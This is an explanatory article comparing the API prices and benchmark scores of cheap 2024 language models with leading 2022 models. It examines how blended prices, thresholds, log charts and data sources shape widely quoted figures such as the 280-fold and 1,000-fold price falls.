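# How quickly AI capability becomes cheap: low-cost models of 2024 compared with the leading models of 2022

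## What does it mean for an AI capability to become cheaper?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google and Anthropic let other firms and programmers use their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and charge by the amount of text. Over the past few years, the price of any given level of performance has dropped steeply, and this is usually what people mean when they say that AI capability is getting cheaper. A very cheap model can reach a test score that only the most expensive model could reach a year or two earlier.

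The price of the best model on the market may not fall even when the price of a given level of performance does. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller (2024) argued that the price of equivalent performance was dropping tenfold a year. Appenzeller also noted that o1, then OpenAI's leading model, cost as much per unit of output as GPT-3 had at its launch.

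### Tokens and the blended price

Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that are often a short word or part of one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English, and 100 tokens are about 75 words. Unusual words break into several tokens. An example in OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens, three of them for the first word. Developers usually quote prices per million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which would fill roughly 2,500 pages of an ordinary book. Models from different developers split the same text differently, so a million tokens may hold somewhat more text for one model than for another.

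Providers charge one price for input tokens (the question and any documents or earlier conversation sent with it) and a higher price for output tokens, which the model generates. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and providers charge for those steps as output even when the user never sees them. Many providers also discount cached input, which is text the model has processed recently and need not process again. In November 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) recorded prices of 0.10 dollars per million input tokens and 0.50 dollars per million output tokens for small models from three American AI developers in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cost 80 times as much, at 8 dollars and 40 dollars.

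A chart needs one price per model, and the usual device is a blended price, an average of the input and output prices that gives input three times the weight of output. Take a model that costs 0.15 dollars per million tokens in and 0.60 out, the prices in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), the launch announcement for a small model:

blended price = (3 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.60) / 4 = 1.05 / 4 = 0.2625

or about 0.26 dollars per million tokens. The weights stand for a typical request. A user who sends 3,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back pays 0.045 cents for the input and 0.06 cents for the output, about a tenth of a cent in all, and that works out at the same 0.26 dollars per million.

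Not every request has this mix of input and output, and the choice of weights can change the result a good deal. Appenzeller took the plain average of the two prices, which would put the same model at 0.375 dollars. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, now assumes seven parts cached input to two parts fresh input and one part output in its *Benchmarking Methodology*. This mix is closer to long working sessions in which a model rereads the same material repeatedly. In *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list, GPT-6.2 Astra costs 8 dollars for input, 0.40 for cached input and 40 for output. The three-to-one blend gives 16.00 dollars and the newer one 5.88. Anyone who joined an old series to a new one without checking the weights would find an apparent price fall of nearly two thirds, even though customers were charged the same prices.

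### Training cost, price of use and cost of use

A developer pays to train a model before selling any of its output, and the training cost stays the same however much the model is used. Answering each request takes further computing, called inference, for which customers pay the API price. If a model cost 100 million dollars to train, the training cost would be 1 dollar per million tokens if customers bought 100 trillion tokens, and 10 cents per million if they bought ten times as many.

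Building a leading model has become much more expensive, while using a model as good as last year's leader has become much cheaper. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive training run at roughly ten times that of GPT-4's in 2023. The term "training cost" often covers only the final run that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that such runs took about $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

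Price also differs from cost, since a provider can charge less than a request costs to serve, or far more. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) describes an abrupt price cut. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna on June 26, 2026 at $1 for input and $6 for output, then cut both prices by 80% on July 30. More efficient serving may explain some of the cut, but competition seems to explain a large part of it. By Woolf's reading of OpenAI's chart, Luna would have lost to a Chinese rival, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the old price.

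Rough estimates of profit margins suggest the same. Huxiu's *我每月花5000元养AI，Anthropic拿走了80%毛利* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Anthropic's gross margin was minus 94% in 2024, meaning it spent $194 on serving customers for every $100 of revenue, and more than 80% on API sales by 2026, according to those figures. Gross margin excludes training costs, and the company was still losing money after all expenses. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reported a net loss of $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion for the quarter that ended in September 2026.

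A falling price is therefore only indirect evidence of a falling cost. Price should track cost more closely for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) argues that many firms can host the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the computing costs.

The posted price can also differ from what a buyer actually pays. Zhu (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence* that bulk discounts and private agreements with large customers are mostly not public. Even OpenAI's public price list includes a 40% discount for background jobs that can wait up to eight hours, and triple rates for the fastest service. The charts use the standard posted price.

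### Scores and thresholds

To hold performance constant, one has to measure it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. GPQA Diamond is a smaller and much harder multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and physics at doctoral level. Both offer four answers to each question, so guessing earns about 25%, and a score of 33% on GPQA Diamond is only about 8 percentage points better than guessing.

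On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. A formula borrowed from chess turns the votes into ratings. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

The performance threshold is the score a model must reach to count as equal to an earlier one. If the earlier model scored 60% on a test, any later model that scores at least 60% counts as its equal, but only on that test. A model can match another on MMLU and still write worse, respond more slowly, or have reached its score partly because the test questions were in its training data.

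Tests also become less useful as models improve. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that models now outperform human baselines on doctoral-level science questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests that includes neither MMLU nor GPQA Diamond. These two tests are still the common basis for comparing 2022 models with 2024 models, because models from both years were tested on them.

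### Three common charts

The most widely cited chart shows how the lowest price for a fixed score has changed over time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, goes through models in order of release and keeps each one that meets this threshold at a lower price than every earlier model that met it. Six invented models and a threshold of 60% illustrate the procedure.

| Model | Month | Score | Blended price (dollars per million tokens) | Kept? |
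|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 20.00 | Yes, sets the threshold |
| B | 6 | 74% | 25.00 | No, dearer than A |
| C | 10 | 57% | 1.50 | No, misses the threshold |
| D | 12 | 66% | 5.00 | Yes |
| E | 18 | 61% | 4.00 | Yes |
| F | 24 | 70% | 0.20 | Yes |

The chart shows the price falling from 20 dollars to 5, then to 4 and then to 0.20. By construction, it can never rise. Model B, the most capable of the six, does not affect the charted price. Neither does C, which missed the threshold by less than three points and cost a small fraction of the price charted at the time. If the threshold had been 57%, C would have made the price fall more than a year earlier.

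Another chart tracks size instead of price, showing the smallest model that reaches a fixed score. Size is the number of parameters, the numerical values that a developer adjusts in training. A model with fewer parameters generally needs less memory and less computing per token, so a small enough model can run on a laptop or a phone. Appenzeller cited a model with 1 billion parameters that outperformed one with 175 billion from three years earlier. The pattern has continued. In August 2026 Willison compared Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, with models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion, and called it "truly astonishing". Unlike price, a model's size can't be changed by a marketing decision. But many developers keep it secret, so the chart is largely limited to open-weight models, and some designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes size a less reliable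 guide to cost.

The remaining chart is a scatter plot of every model on sale at a given date, with price on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical. The models that no other model beats on both price and score form the price-performance frontier, a line running from cheap, low-scoring models to expensive, high-scoring ones. In a chart that Willison reproduced in November 2026, which used cost per task instead of price per token, Meta's small model Muse Ember was on the frontier, scoring about 36 at 14 cents. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 was well off it, scoring about 34.5 at 25 cents.

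As new models arrive, the frontier moves up and to the left. Among the invented models, C, D and B form the frontier at month 12. By month 24 only F and B remain, because F scores higher and costs less than every other model except B. Between those months, the lowest price for a score of 60% fell from 5 dollars to 0.20, and the best score available for 5 dollars rose from 66% to 70%. The lowest-price chart shows only the fall in price, at a single score. The scatter plot also shows which kinds of model make up each part of the frontier. When Gundlach and colleagues plotted GPQA Diamond results as of November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the low-price and middle part, while the top was mostly closed models.

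### The logarithmic axis and the yearly factor

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found input prices from 0.01 to 150 dollars per million tokens, a 15,000-fold range. On an ordinary axis 15 centimetres tall, a price of 1 dollar would sit one millimetre above the bottom, and lower prices would be hard to distinguish from zero. Chart makers therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 100 dollars to 10 dollars is the same as the distance from 1 dollar to 10 cents.

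A straight downward line on a logarithmic axis means that the price falls by the same factor every year. A steeper line means a larger factor, and a line that flattens out means that the decline is slowing, even if prices are still falling. The length of a drop does not show how many dollars are saved. The drop from E to F in the table is a factor of 20, so it looks more than twice as long as the drop from A to D, which is a factor of 4. But the drop from E to F saves $3.80 per million tokens, while the drop from A to D saves $15.

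Different studies cover different stretches of time, so comparing them requires a common unit, the yearly factor:

yearly factor = (total factor)^(12 / months elapsed)

From A to F, the price falls from 20 dollars to 0.20 dollars, a factor of 100 in 24 months. The yearly factor is 100 raised to the power 12/24, which is the square root of 100, or 10. Yearly factors multiply (10 × 10 = 100), so dividing 100 by two years to get 50 would be wrong. A fall by a factor of 10 is a fall of 90%, and a fall by a factor of 2 is a fall of 50%.

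The formula uses only the first and last prices, so the result can change greatly with the choice of either. If the invented series ends at month 18, with E at 4 dollars, the total factor is 5 and the yearly factor is only 2.9. Including the release six months later raises the yearly factor to 10. Epoch AI reduces this dependence by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the prices it keeps, with a minimum of four. For A, D, E and F, that line gives a yearly factor of about 7.7 rather than 10. Short periods need the most care because the exponent magnifies any price change in them. An eightfold price cut over three months becomes 8^4, or 4,096-fold a year, although no one has observed the market sustain that pace for a full year.

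## How did cheap models of 2024 compare with the best models of 2022?

In November 2022 OpenAI charged programmers 20 dollars per million tokens for GPT-3.5, the most capable model it then sold. By October 2024 Google was charging 7 cents per million tokens for a model that scored ten points higher on MMLU. This is the best-known comparison between the two years, but there are several others, with price falls from about 76-fold to 1,000-fold. They use different starting models or price dates, and one compares parameter counts instead of prices.

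Most of the entries below come from Epoch AI's price table. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so it isn't a 2022 model, but it was a much harder target for the cheap models of 2024.

| Model | Developer | Date | Blended price (dollars per million tokens) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | November 2021 | 60.00 | 43.9 |
| GPT-3, after a price cut | OpenAI | September 2022 | 20.00 | 43.9 |
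| PaLM | Google | May 2022 | not on sale | above 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | November 2022 | 20.00 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 37.50 | 86 |
| Phi-3-mini | Microsoft | May 2024 | none listed | above 60 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | July 2024 | 0.26 | 82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Meta | September 2024 | 0.08 | 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | Google | October 2024 | 0.07 | 75 |

### GPT-3.5 and the 280-fold fall

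*AI Index 2025*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), made the comparison between GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B famous. It reported that the price fell more than 280-fold, from $20 to 7 cents, which is a ratio of 286. The 7 cents is a rounded figure. Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B is now production ready*, lists prices of 3.75 cents for input and 15 cents for output. These blend to 6.56 cents, which makes the fall 305-fold.

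The dates matter more than the rounding. Stanford HAI gave the period as "approximately 18 months", both in its summary and in the chapter behind it, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025). But November 2022 and October 2024 are 23 months apart, and the yearly factor depends heavily on the difference:

over 18 months: 286^(12/18) ≈ 43

over 23 months: 286^(12/23) ≈ 19

The exact dates, 30 November 2022 and 3 October 2024, are just over 22 months apart, which means the price fell by a factor of about 22 per year. Either way, using the 18-month figure makes the fall look roughly twice as fast. By April 2023, 18 months before October 2024, GPT-3.5's level of performance already cost only 2 dollars, and the fall from there to 7 cents was 29-fold.

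Epoch AI's table has five models between the two endpoints. The last column gives each step's share of the total fall on a logarithmic scale, calculated as the logarithm of the step's factor divided by the logarithm of 286.

| Model | Date in the table | Blended price (dollars) | MMLU | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 November 2022 | 20.00 | 64.8 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 March 2023 | 2.00 | 68 | 41% |
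| GPT-3.5 Turbo, later version | 6 November 2023 | 0.75 | 68 | 17% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4 March 2024 | 0.50 | 71 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 | 0.13 | 79 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 July 2024 | 0.10 | 71 | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 3 October 2024 | 0.07 | 75 | 6% |

A single tenfold price cut about three months into the period accounts for two fifths of the fall on a logarithmic scale, and for $18 of the $19.93 saved. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to Flash-8B, the price fell 29-fold in 19 months, or about 8-fold a year. Treating 19-fold or 43-fold a year as the market's normal pace therefore means relying heavily on one price change by one company.

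According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, engineers had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% since December, and the company was passing the savings on. Programmers could now buy GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model inside ChatGPT, for the first time. Willison's *OpenAI*, a short note on the launch, put its price at a tenth of that of text-davinci-003, the model they had been buying. Early testers switched from the old model to the new one with only small changes to their prompts. The largest price cut therefore seems to reflect a real drop in cost, at least by the company's account, and customers got much the same product.

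Two of the later steps are dated too early. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, reports that OpenAI still charged 1 dollar per million input tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo in December 2023. In a blend of three input tokens to one output token, input at that price contributes 75 cents, so the blended price could have been 75 cents in November only if output had been free. The 75-cent price fits the version that Epoch AI lists under January 2024.

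Gemini 1.5 Flash has a similar problem. Verdict, a business technology site, gave its original prices as $0.35 for input and $1.05 for output, a blend of about 53 cents, slightly more than Claude 3 Haiku cost. Google's *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more* shows that the 13-cent price took effect only on 12 August 2024. Another Google model, Gemma 2 9B, also met the threshold at 13 cents, and Epoch AI dates it to late June. If that date is right, the price reached 13 cents about six weeks later than the table suggests. Neither correction changes the endpoints, so the total is still 286-fold.

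Flash-8B, the last model in the series, scored 75, above the threshold of 64.8, and could also read images. Willison calculated that having the model describe all 68,000 pictures in a personal photo library, at 260 input tokens and about 100 output tokens each, would cost 1.68 dollars. The same number of tokens would have cost about 490 dollars at text-davinci-003's price, and text-davinci-003 could not read images.

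Some later reports changed or omitted the figure's conditions. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025), a reprint of a news story from *Nature*, described it as the price of scoring "just over 60%" on MMLU, a threshold from the Index's separate comparison of model sizes. BOND, an investment firm, wrote that the cost per token of running language models had fallen by an estimated 99.7% between 2022 and 2024. The percentage matches a fall from 20 dollars to 7 cents, but BOND left out the fixed score and treated a price as a cost. Leaving out the score is misleading because the most expensive models of 2024 cost more per token than GPT-3.5 had. Epoch AI lists Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, at 30 dollars.

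### GPT-3 and the 1,000-fold fall

Appenzeller's analysis starts a year earlier and uses a lower threshold. For each month from November 2021, when GPT-3 became publicly available, it finds the cheapest model that scored at least 42 on MMLU. Appenzeller took old prices from archived web pages and, to keep the search manageable, considered only models from OpenAI and Anthropic and Meta's Llama models as hosted by other companies. At the start, only GPT-3 qualified, at 60 dollars. By November 2024, the cheapest was Llama 3.2 3B, which the hosting company Together.ai sold for 6 cents.

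That is a 1,000-fold fall in three years, or tenfold a year. Appenzeller gave the example of a person who talks for ten hours every day, producing about 36 million words in a year. A model of GPT-3's class could now process those words for about 2 dollars, compared with about 2,000 dollars at GPT-3's launch price.

However, OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-3 to 20 dollars by September 2022, according to Epoch AI's table. This later price is arguably the better starting point for a comparison with 2022, because customers were paying it at the end of that year. Starting there reduces the total price drop to 333-fold, but it also shortens the period to a little over 26 months, and the yearly factor rises from 10 to about 14. The rate is faster because the later start excludes nine months in which the price fell only threefold.

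Using GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 as the threshold made little difference to the price comparison. GPT-3.5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-3, but by the end of 2022 OpenAI charged 20 dollars for either. In October 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B was the cheapest model in Epoch AI's table at both levels. Even Llama 3.2 3B, Appenzeller's example, scored 64, less than a point below GPT-3.5.

At a higher level of capability, the measured fall in price depends heavily on the threshold. Appenzeller repeated the exercise for a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4, and found that the price fell 62-fold from March 2023 to November 2024, or about 12-fold a year. OpenAI reported a score of 82 for GPT-4o mini, one point too low to count. By Appenzeller's simple average of input and output prices, GPT-4 cost 45 dollars and GPT-4o mini cost 37.5 cents, so a threshold of 82 would have made the fall at least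 120-fold.

Appenzeller called the method "far from perfect". Developers can train a model on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose, and some of the scores came from tests that first gave the model a few worked examples. The search may also have missed somewhat cheaper models. The conclusion that prices were falling roughly tenfold a year holds despite these problems, but the method is too imprecise to make much of a difference as small as that between 10-fold and 14-fold.

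### PaLM and Phi-3-mini

Stanford HAI also compared model sizes. It reported that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. In 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed the same mark with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction. In Gradient Flow's interview *An In-Depth Look at the Stanford AI Index Report*, Nestor Maslej, the Index's editor-in-chief, dated the two models to May 2022 and May 2024, which makes the reduction about 12-fold a year.

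This figure often appears next to the 280-fold one, but the two measure different changes. Google published PaLM's scores but did not put the model on general sale in 2022, so it has no 2022 price to compare with later prices.

The phrase "leading model of 2022" can therefore mean the best model that anyone had built or the best that a customer could buy. PaLM is a candidate for the first, and text-davinci-003, whose size OpenAI did not publish, is the obvious candidate for the second. PaLM can be used to compare sizes and text-davinci-003 to compare prices, but neither can be used for both.

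PaLM is also a doubtful choice for the smallest model above 60% on MMLU. DeepMind reported in March 2022 that Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.5%. The reduction in parameters from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini is about 18-fold, or roughly 4-fold a year. That is still a large change in two years, but the 142-fold figure is much higher, largely because PaLM was unusually big.

A lower parameter count matters most to people who run models on their own machines. In March 2023, Willison's laptop, with 64 gigabytes of memory, could only just run a GPT-3-class model. By December 2024 the same laptop had run several models that Willison considered GPT-4-class, including Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, so all of the improvement came from the models and the software around them. Willison also ran Llama 3.2 3B, which takes up less than 2 gigabytes, on a phone.

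In the Index's next edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performed comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

### GPT-4o mini and text-davinci-003

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini in July 2024, it said the cost per token had dropped by 99% since text-davinci-003. OpenAI set both prices, and the Stanford comparison also starts from text-davinci-003, at $20 per million tokens.

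The blended price fell from 20 dollars to 26 cents, a drop of 98.7%, or 76-fold, so the 99% figure is a fair rounding. The drop varied between users because text-davinci-003 had one price for all tokens, while GPT-4o mini's output tokens cost four times as much as its input tokens. Input became 133 times cheaper and output 33 times cheaper. The price therefore fell by a much larger factor for a firm that feeds the model long documents and asks for short summaries than for one that asks for long texts from short instructions.

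Over the roughly 20 months between the two models, the blended price fell about 14-fold a year. This drop is smaller than the Stanford figure because GPT-4o mini was not the cheapest model that beat GPT-3.5. It cost four times as much as Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, but scored 82 on MMLU to Flash-8B's 75. OpenAI considered it good enough to replace GPT-3.5 in the free version of ChatGPT.

At launch, GPT-4o mini cost half as much as Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google responded three weeks later by announcing a fourfold cut to Flash's price, which made it half the price of GPT-4o mini. Willison (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop*, pointed out that customers willing to wait up to 24 hours for results could still get GPT-4o mini for the same price as Flash.

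### GPT-4 as a harder target

GPT-4 scored 86 on MMLU when it was released in March 2023, 21 points more than GPT-3.5 had scored less than four months earlier. The cheap models of 2024 caught up with GPT-4 on some tests but not others. The next table uses Epoch AI's figures for the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 by the end of 2024. HumanEval tests how well a model writes short computer programs.

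| Test | GPT-4's score | Cheapest match by end of 2024 | Its score | Its price (dollars) | Fall from 37.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86 | 2.19 | 17-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 33 | Phi 4 | 53 | 0.12 | about 310-fold |
| HumanEval | 67 | Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 0.10 | 375-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,186 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 1,211 | 0.07 | about 540-fold |

The 7-cent model that overtook GPT-3.5 on MMLU also overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, but it scored 11 points below GPT-4 on MMLU. Matching GPT-4 on MMLU still cost more than 2 dollars. The table lists that price under May 2024, but it reflects a cut of more than half that Google did not announce until September, in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024).

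The gap on MMLU closed in February 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88 at a price of 18 cents. That increased the fall in price from 17-fold to about 210-fold. The gap may also have been smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI's table has no MMLU score for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in the last week of December 2024 at a price of 48 cents. By late 2024, models costing a few cents had matched the leading models of 2022 on all the usual tests, but had matched GPT-4 on only some of them.

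Willison recalled that in December 2023 no other laboratory had produced a better model than OpenAI's GPT-4. A year later, 18 organisations had produced a total of 70 models, at various prices, that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena.

### Altman's 150-fold fall

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (quoted in Willison, 2025) that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As evidence, he cited the most quoted figure for GPT-4, a fall of about 150-fold in the price per token from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024.

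OpenAI's own prices do not support this for GPT-4o. GPT-4 had a blended price of 37.50 dollars. GPT-4o cost 7.50 dollars at its release in May 2024, a fifth as much, and the August 2024 version cost 4.38 dollars, an 8.6-fold drop from GPT-4. The drop was 12-fold by the end of the year if only input tokens are counted, which is the most favourable method. *Prices Tumble*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, independently put the cut in OpenAI's prices between March 2023 and November 2024 at nearly 90%, or a little under tenfold.

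The figure does fit GPT-4o mini, which also came out in mid-2024, in July. Its blended price was 143 times lower than GPT-4's, with input 200 times cheaper and output 100 times cheaper. Altman probably meant the smaller model but named the larger one. The difference matters because a reader would naturally take his sentence to mean that OpenAI's flagship had become 150 times cheaper.

It is debatable whether GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 offer the same level of AI. GPT-4o mini scored four points lower on MMLU but 87 points higher on Chatbot Arena, enough to win about 62% of votes between the two. It also did better at writing code. Customers who wanted a pleasant chatbot or short programs could reasonably have considered it a replacement for GPT-4, but those who needed GPT-4's breadth of knowledge might not have.

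The price fell at a rate of about 40-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, but only 4- to 5-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, so the example also doesn't illustrate the tenfold rule that Altman drew from it.

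## Where do the prices and scores come from, and can they be trusted?

Most published comparisons of AI prices draw on the same few trackers, which borrow heavily from one another. Many of the posted prices and test results come from one company, Artificial Analysis, which publishes a yearly survey called the *AI Review*. Epoch AI combined that company's data with its own records to build the price table behind the GPT-3.5 comparison. Stanford's AI Index mostly republishes figures collected by others, so a Stanford chart that agrees with one from Epoch AI does not independently confirm it.

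Several other sources fill gaps. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of web pages, including price lists. OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every developer, publishes how many tokens each model processes. LMArena runs the blind votes formerly called Chatbot Arena. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects catalogue prices from cloud companies, and its *AIKoD data* explains how it does this.

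| Source | What it records | Who runs it | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Posted prices, speed, its own test results | A company serving engineers and firms | Free to view, all rights reserved |
| Epoch AI | Test scores and some older prices | A non-profit research institute | Free to reuse with credit |
| Internet Archive | Dated copies of web pages | A non-profit library | Free to view |
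| OpenRouter | Tokens and requests for each model, prices | A company that charges buyers a small fee | Rankings free to reuse with credit |
| LMArena | Ratings from blind votes | A company that began as a Berkeley research project | Ratings free to view |
| OECD | Prices at 51 cloud providers, averaged scores | An intergovernmental organisation | Charts public, database internal |
| Stanford AI Index | A selection of others' figures | A university institute | Free to read |

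Some of these organizations have ties to the market they measure. Andreessen Horowitz, which published Appenzeller's estimate that prices fall tenfold each year, has invested in OpenRouter and LMArena. OpenAI paid to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI runs. These ties do not mean that any figure is wrong, and anyone can check the older prices against archived pages.

None of the trackers covered 2022 as it happened. The OECD's public charts begin in 2023, and the archived price and usage data that researchers have recovered begin between late 2023 and early 2024. The 2022 prices in Epoch AI's table therefore come from the institute's own records, which supplied 9 of the 36 distinct price observations (those for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2). This means the 280-fold fall is calculated from a starting price from one source and a final price from another. The comparison is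 reliable in this case because OpenAI and Google both posted their prices publicly.

Archived pages are a fairly good record of past prices. A program can read the data in Artificial Analysis's pages even where the visible table appears only in a browser. Zhu used this data to reconstruct most of a panel of 21,024 prices for 3,208 models. Gaps between captures matter little because posted prices rarely change. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that the price changed in only 4.8% of the months in which a closed model was on sale.

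Changing sources partway through a series is riskier. Zhu took prices from archived pages for every month up to July 2026 and from live pages for August. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 were new. Yet for the 203 models with a price in both months, the median price change was zero. A careless reader would mistake the change in collection method for an upheaval in the market.

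A tracker that shows only current prices can also lead people to mistakenly pair a later price with a model's original release date. This probably explains why Epoch AI's table lists Gemini 1.5 Flash's August 2024 price under May 2024.

Usage data can show whether anyone buys the models that set the lowest price. Zhang, Zhang and Xu report that traffic on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, and that the ten largest model versions received 88% of paid revenue in the median week. But OpenRouter's buyers are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch models, and programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies. The data exclude large firms with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or similar products directly.

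### Which price to record

An open-weight model can have dozens of prices because many companies host it. Epoch AI uses the developer's own price if there is one, and otherwise the median across hosts. The OECD uses the average. Appenzeller used a single host's price for Llama 3.2 3B, and Artificial Analysis's review of 2024 seems to have used the cheapest price.

| Price used for Llama 3.2 3B in late 2024 | Dollars per million tokens | Fall from GPT-3's 60 dollars | Yearly factor over three years |
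|---|---|---|---|
| Median across hosts | 0.08 | 750-fold | 9 |
| Together.ai | 0.06 | 1,000-fold | 10 |
| Apparently the cheapest host | 0.01 | 6,000-fold | 18 |

The lowest price is what a buyer would pay if they accepted any host, however slow or little known. The median is closer to what a buyer would pay without searching much. A single expensive host can raise the average sharply. If four hosts charge 2, 3, 4 and 31 cents, the lowest price is 2 cents, the median is 3.5 cents and the average is 10 cents.

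Launch discounts cause a similar problem. Zhu found one model with three prices at its release: the developer's discounted price, the regular price recorded by an aggregator, and the prices of resellers. DeepSeek, for example, sold DeepSeek-V3 at 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output until February 2025, a blended price of 17.5 cents. Epoch AI's table lists 48 cents from the model's release in December 2024, which matches the later regular price. The table therefore overstates what early customers paid, but a chart based on the launch discount would have shown a price that lasted only about six weeks.

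Discounts, by contrast, mean that list prices understate the fall for customers who could use them. OpenAI sold no cheaper batch service in 2022, but by mid-2024 it charged half price for jobs that could wait up to 24 hours. At that rate GPT-4o mini cost 13 cents, and the fall from text-davinci-003 was about 152-fold instead of 76-fold. Discounts for cached input also became available during 2024. It is unknown whether list prices also understate the fall for customers with private contracts, because the terms are mostly not public.

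Several providers have free tiers that let developers make a limited number of requests, and a scraper may record the price as zero. One such entry would permanently set the price on a lowest-price chart to zero, which a logarithmic axis cannot show. Zhang, Zhang and Xu treated free versions as separate products and left them out of their revenue calculations.

Reasoning models also make prices harder to compare, because they produce many more tokens for each answer. Epoch AI left them out of its price trends. The OECD keeps them and multiplies the output price by a coefficient, which its note defines as the final output tokens divided by all output tokens, including hidden ones. As worded, this would make a reasoning model look cheaper the more it reasoned, so the OECD presumably meant the inverse.

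These choices affect the exact rate more than the overall conclusion. If the price at one end of a two-year series is wrong by a factor of two, the yearly factor is wrong by the square root of two, or about 1.4. An error of that size could turn a 14-fold yearly fall into a 20-fold one, but it wouldn't cast doubt on a total fall of more than a hundredfold.

### Who ran the tests

The scores come from more varied sources than the prices. Of the 4,605 scores that Zhu assembled, 23% came from Epoch AI's own tests, 34% from other organisations' leaderboards and 26% from the model's developer. The remaining 17% had no stated source. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten tests that link older models to newer ones, about twice their share on the other tests. Comparisons across several years therefore rely more than other comparisons on scores that developers reported for their own models.

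Artificial Analysis's 2024 index averaged MMLU, GPQA Diamond, a mathematics test and HumanEval. For some older models, the company estimated the result from the laboratories' claims. Epoch AI likewise filled gaps with developers' figures.

Even careful testers get slightly different results. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI had 33 GPQA Diamond results in common, and their scores differed by 2.9 percentage points on average, with neither consistently higher. Chance alone would produce differences of about this size, because the test has only 198 questions. Such small differences can have a large effect when a price depends on whether a model reaches an exact score. In March 2024, the charted price of matching GPT-4 on this test fell from 6 dollars to 50 cents because Claude 3 Haiku scored 33%, exactly GPT-4's score. If Haiku had scored one point lower, the price would have stayed at 6 dollars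 until at least mid-April. GPT-4's 33% was also an assumption, because Epoch AI had no result for the original version and used that of the June 2023 version, which had performed similarly on other tests.

### Contamination

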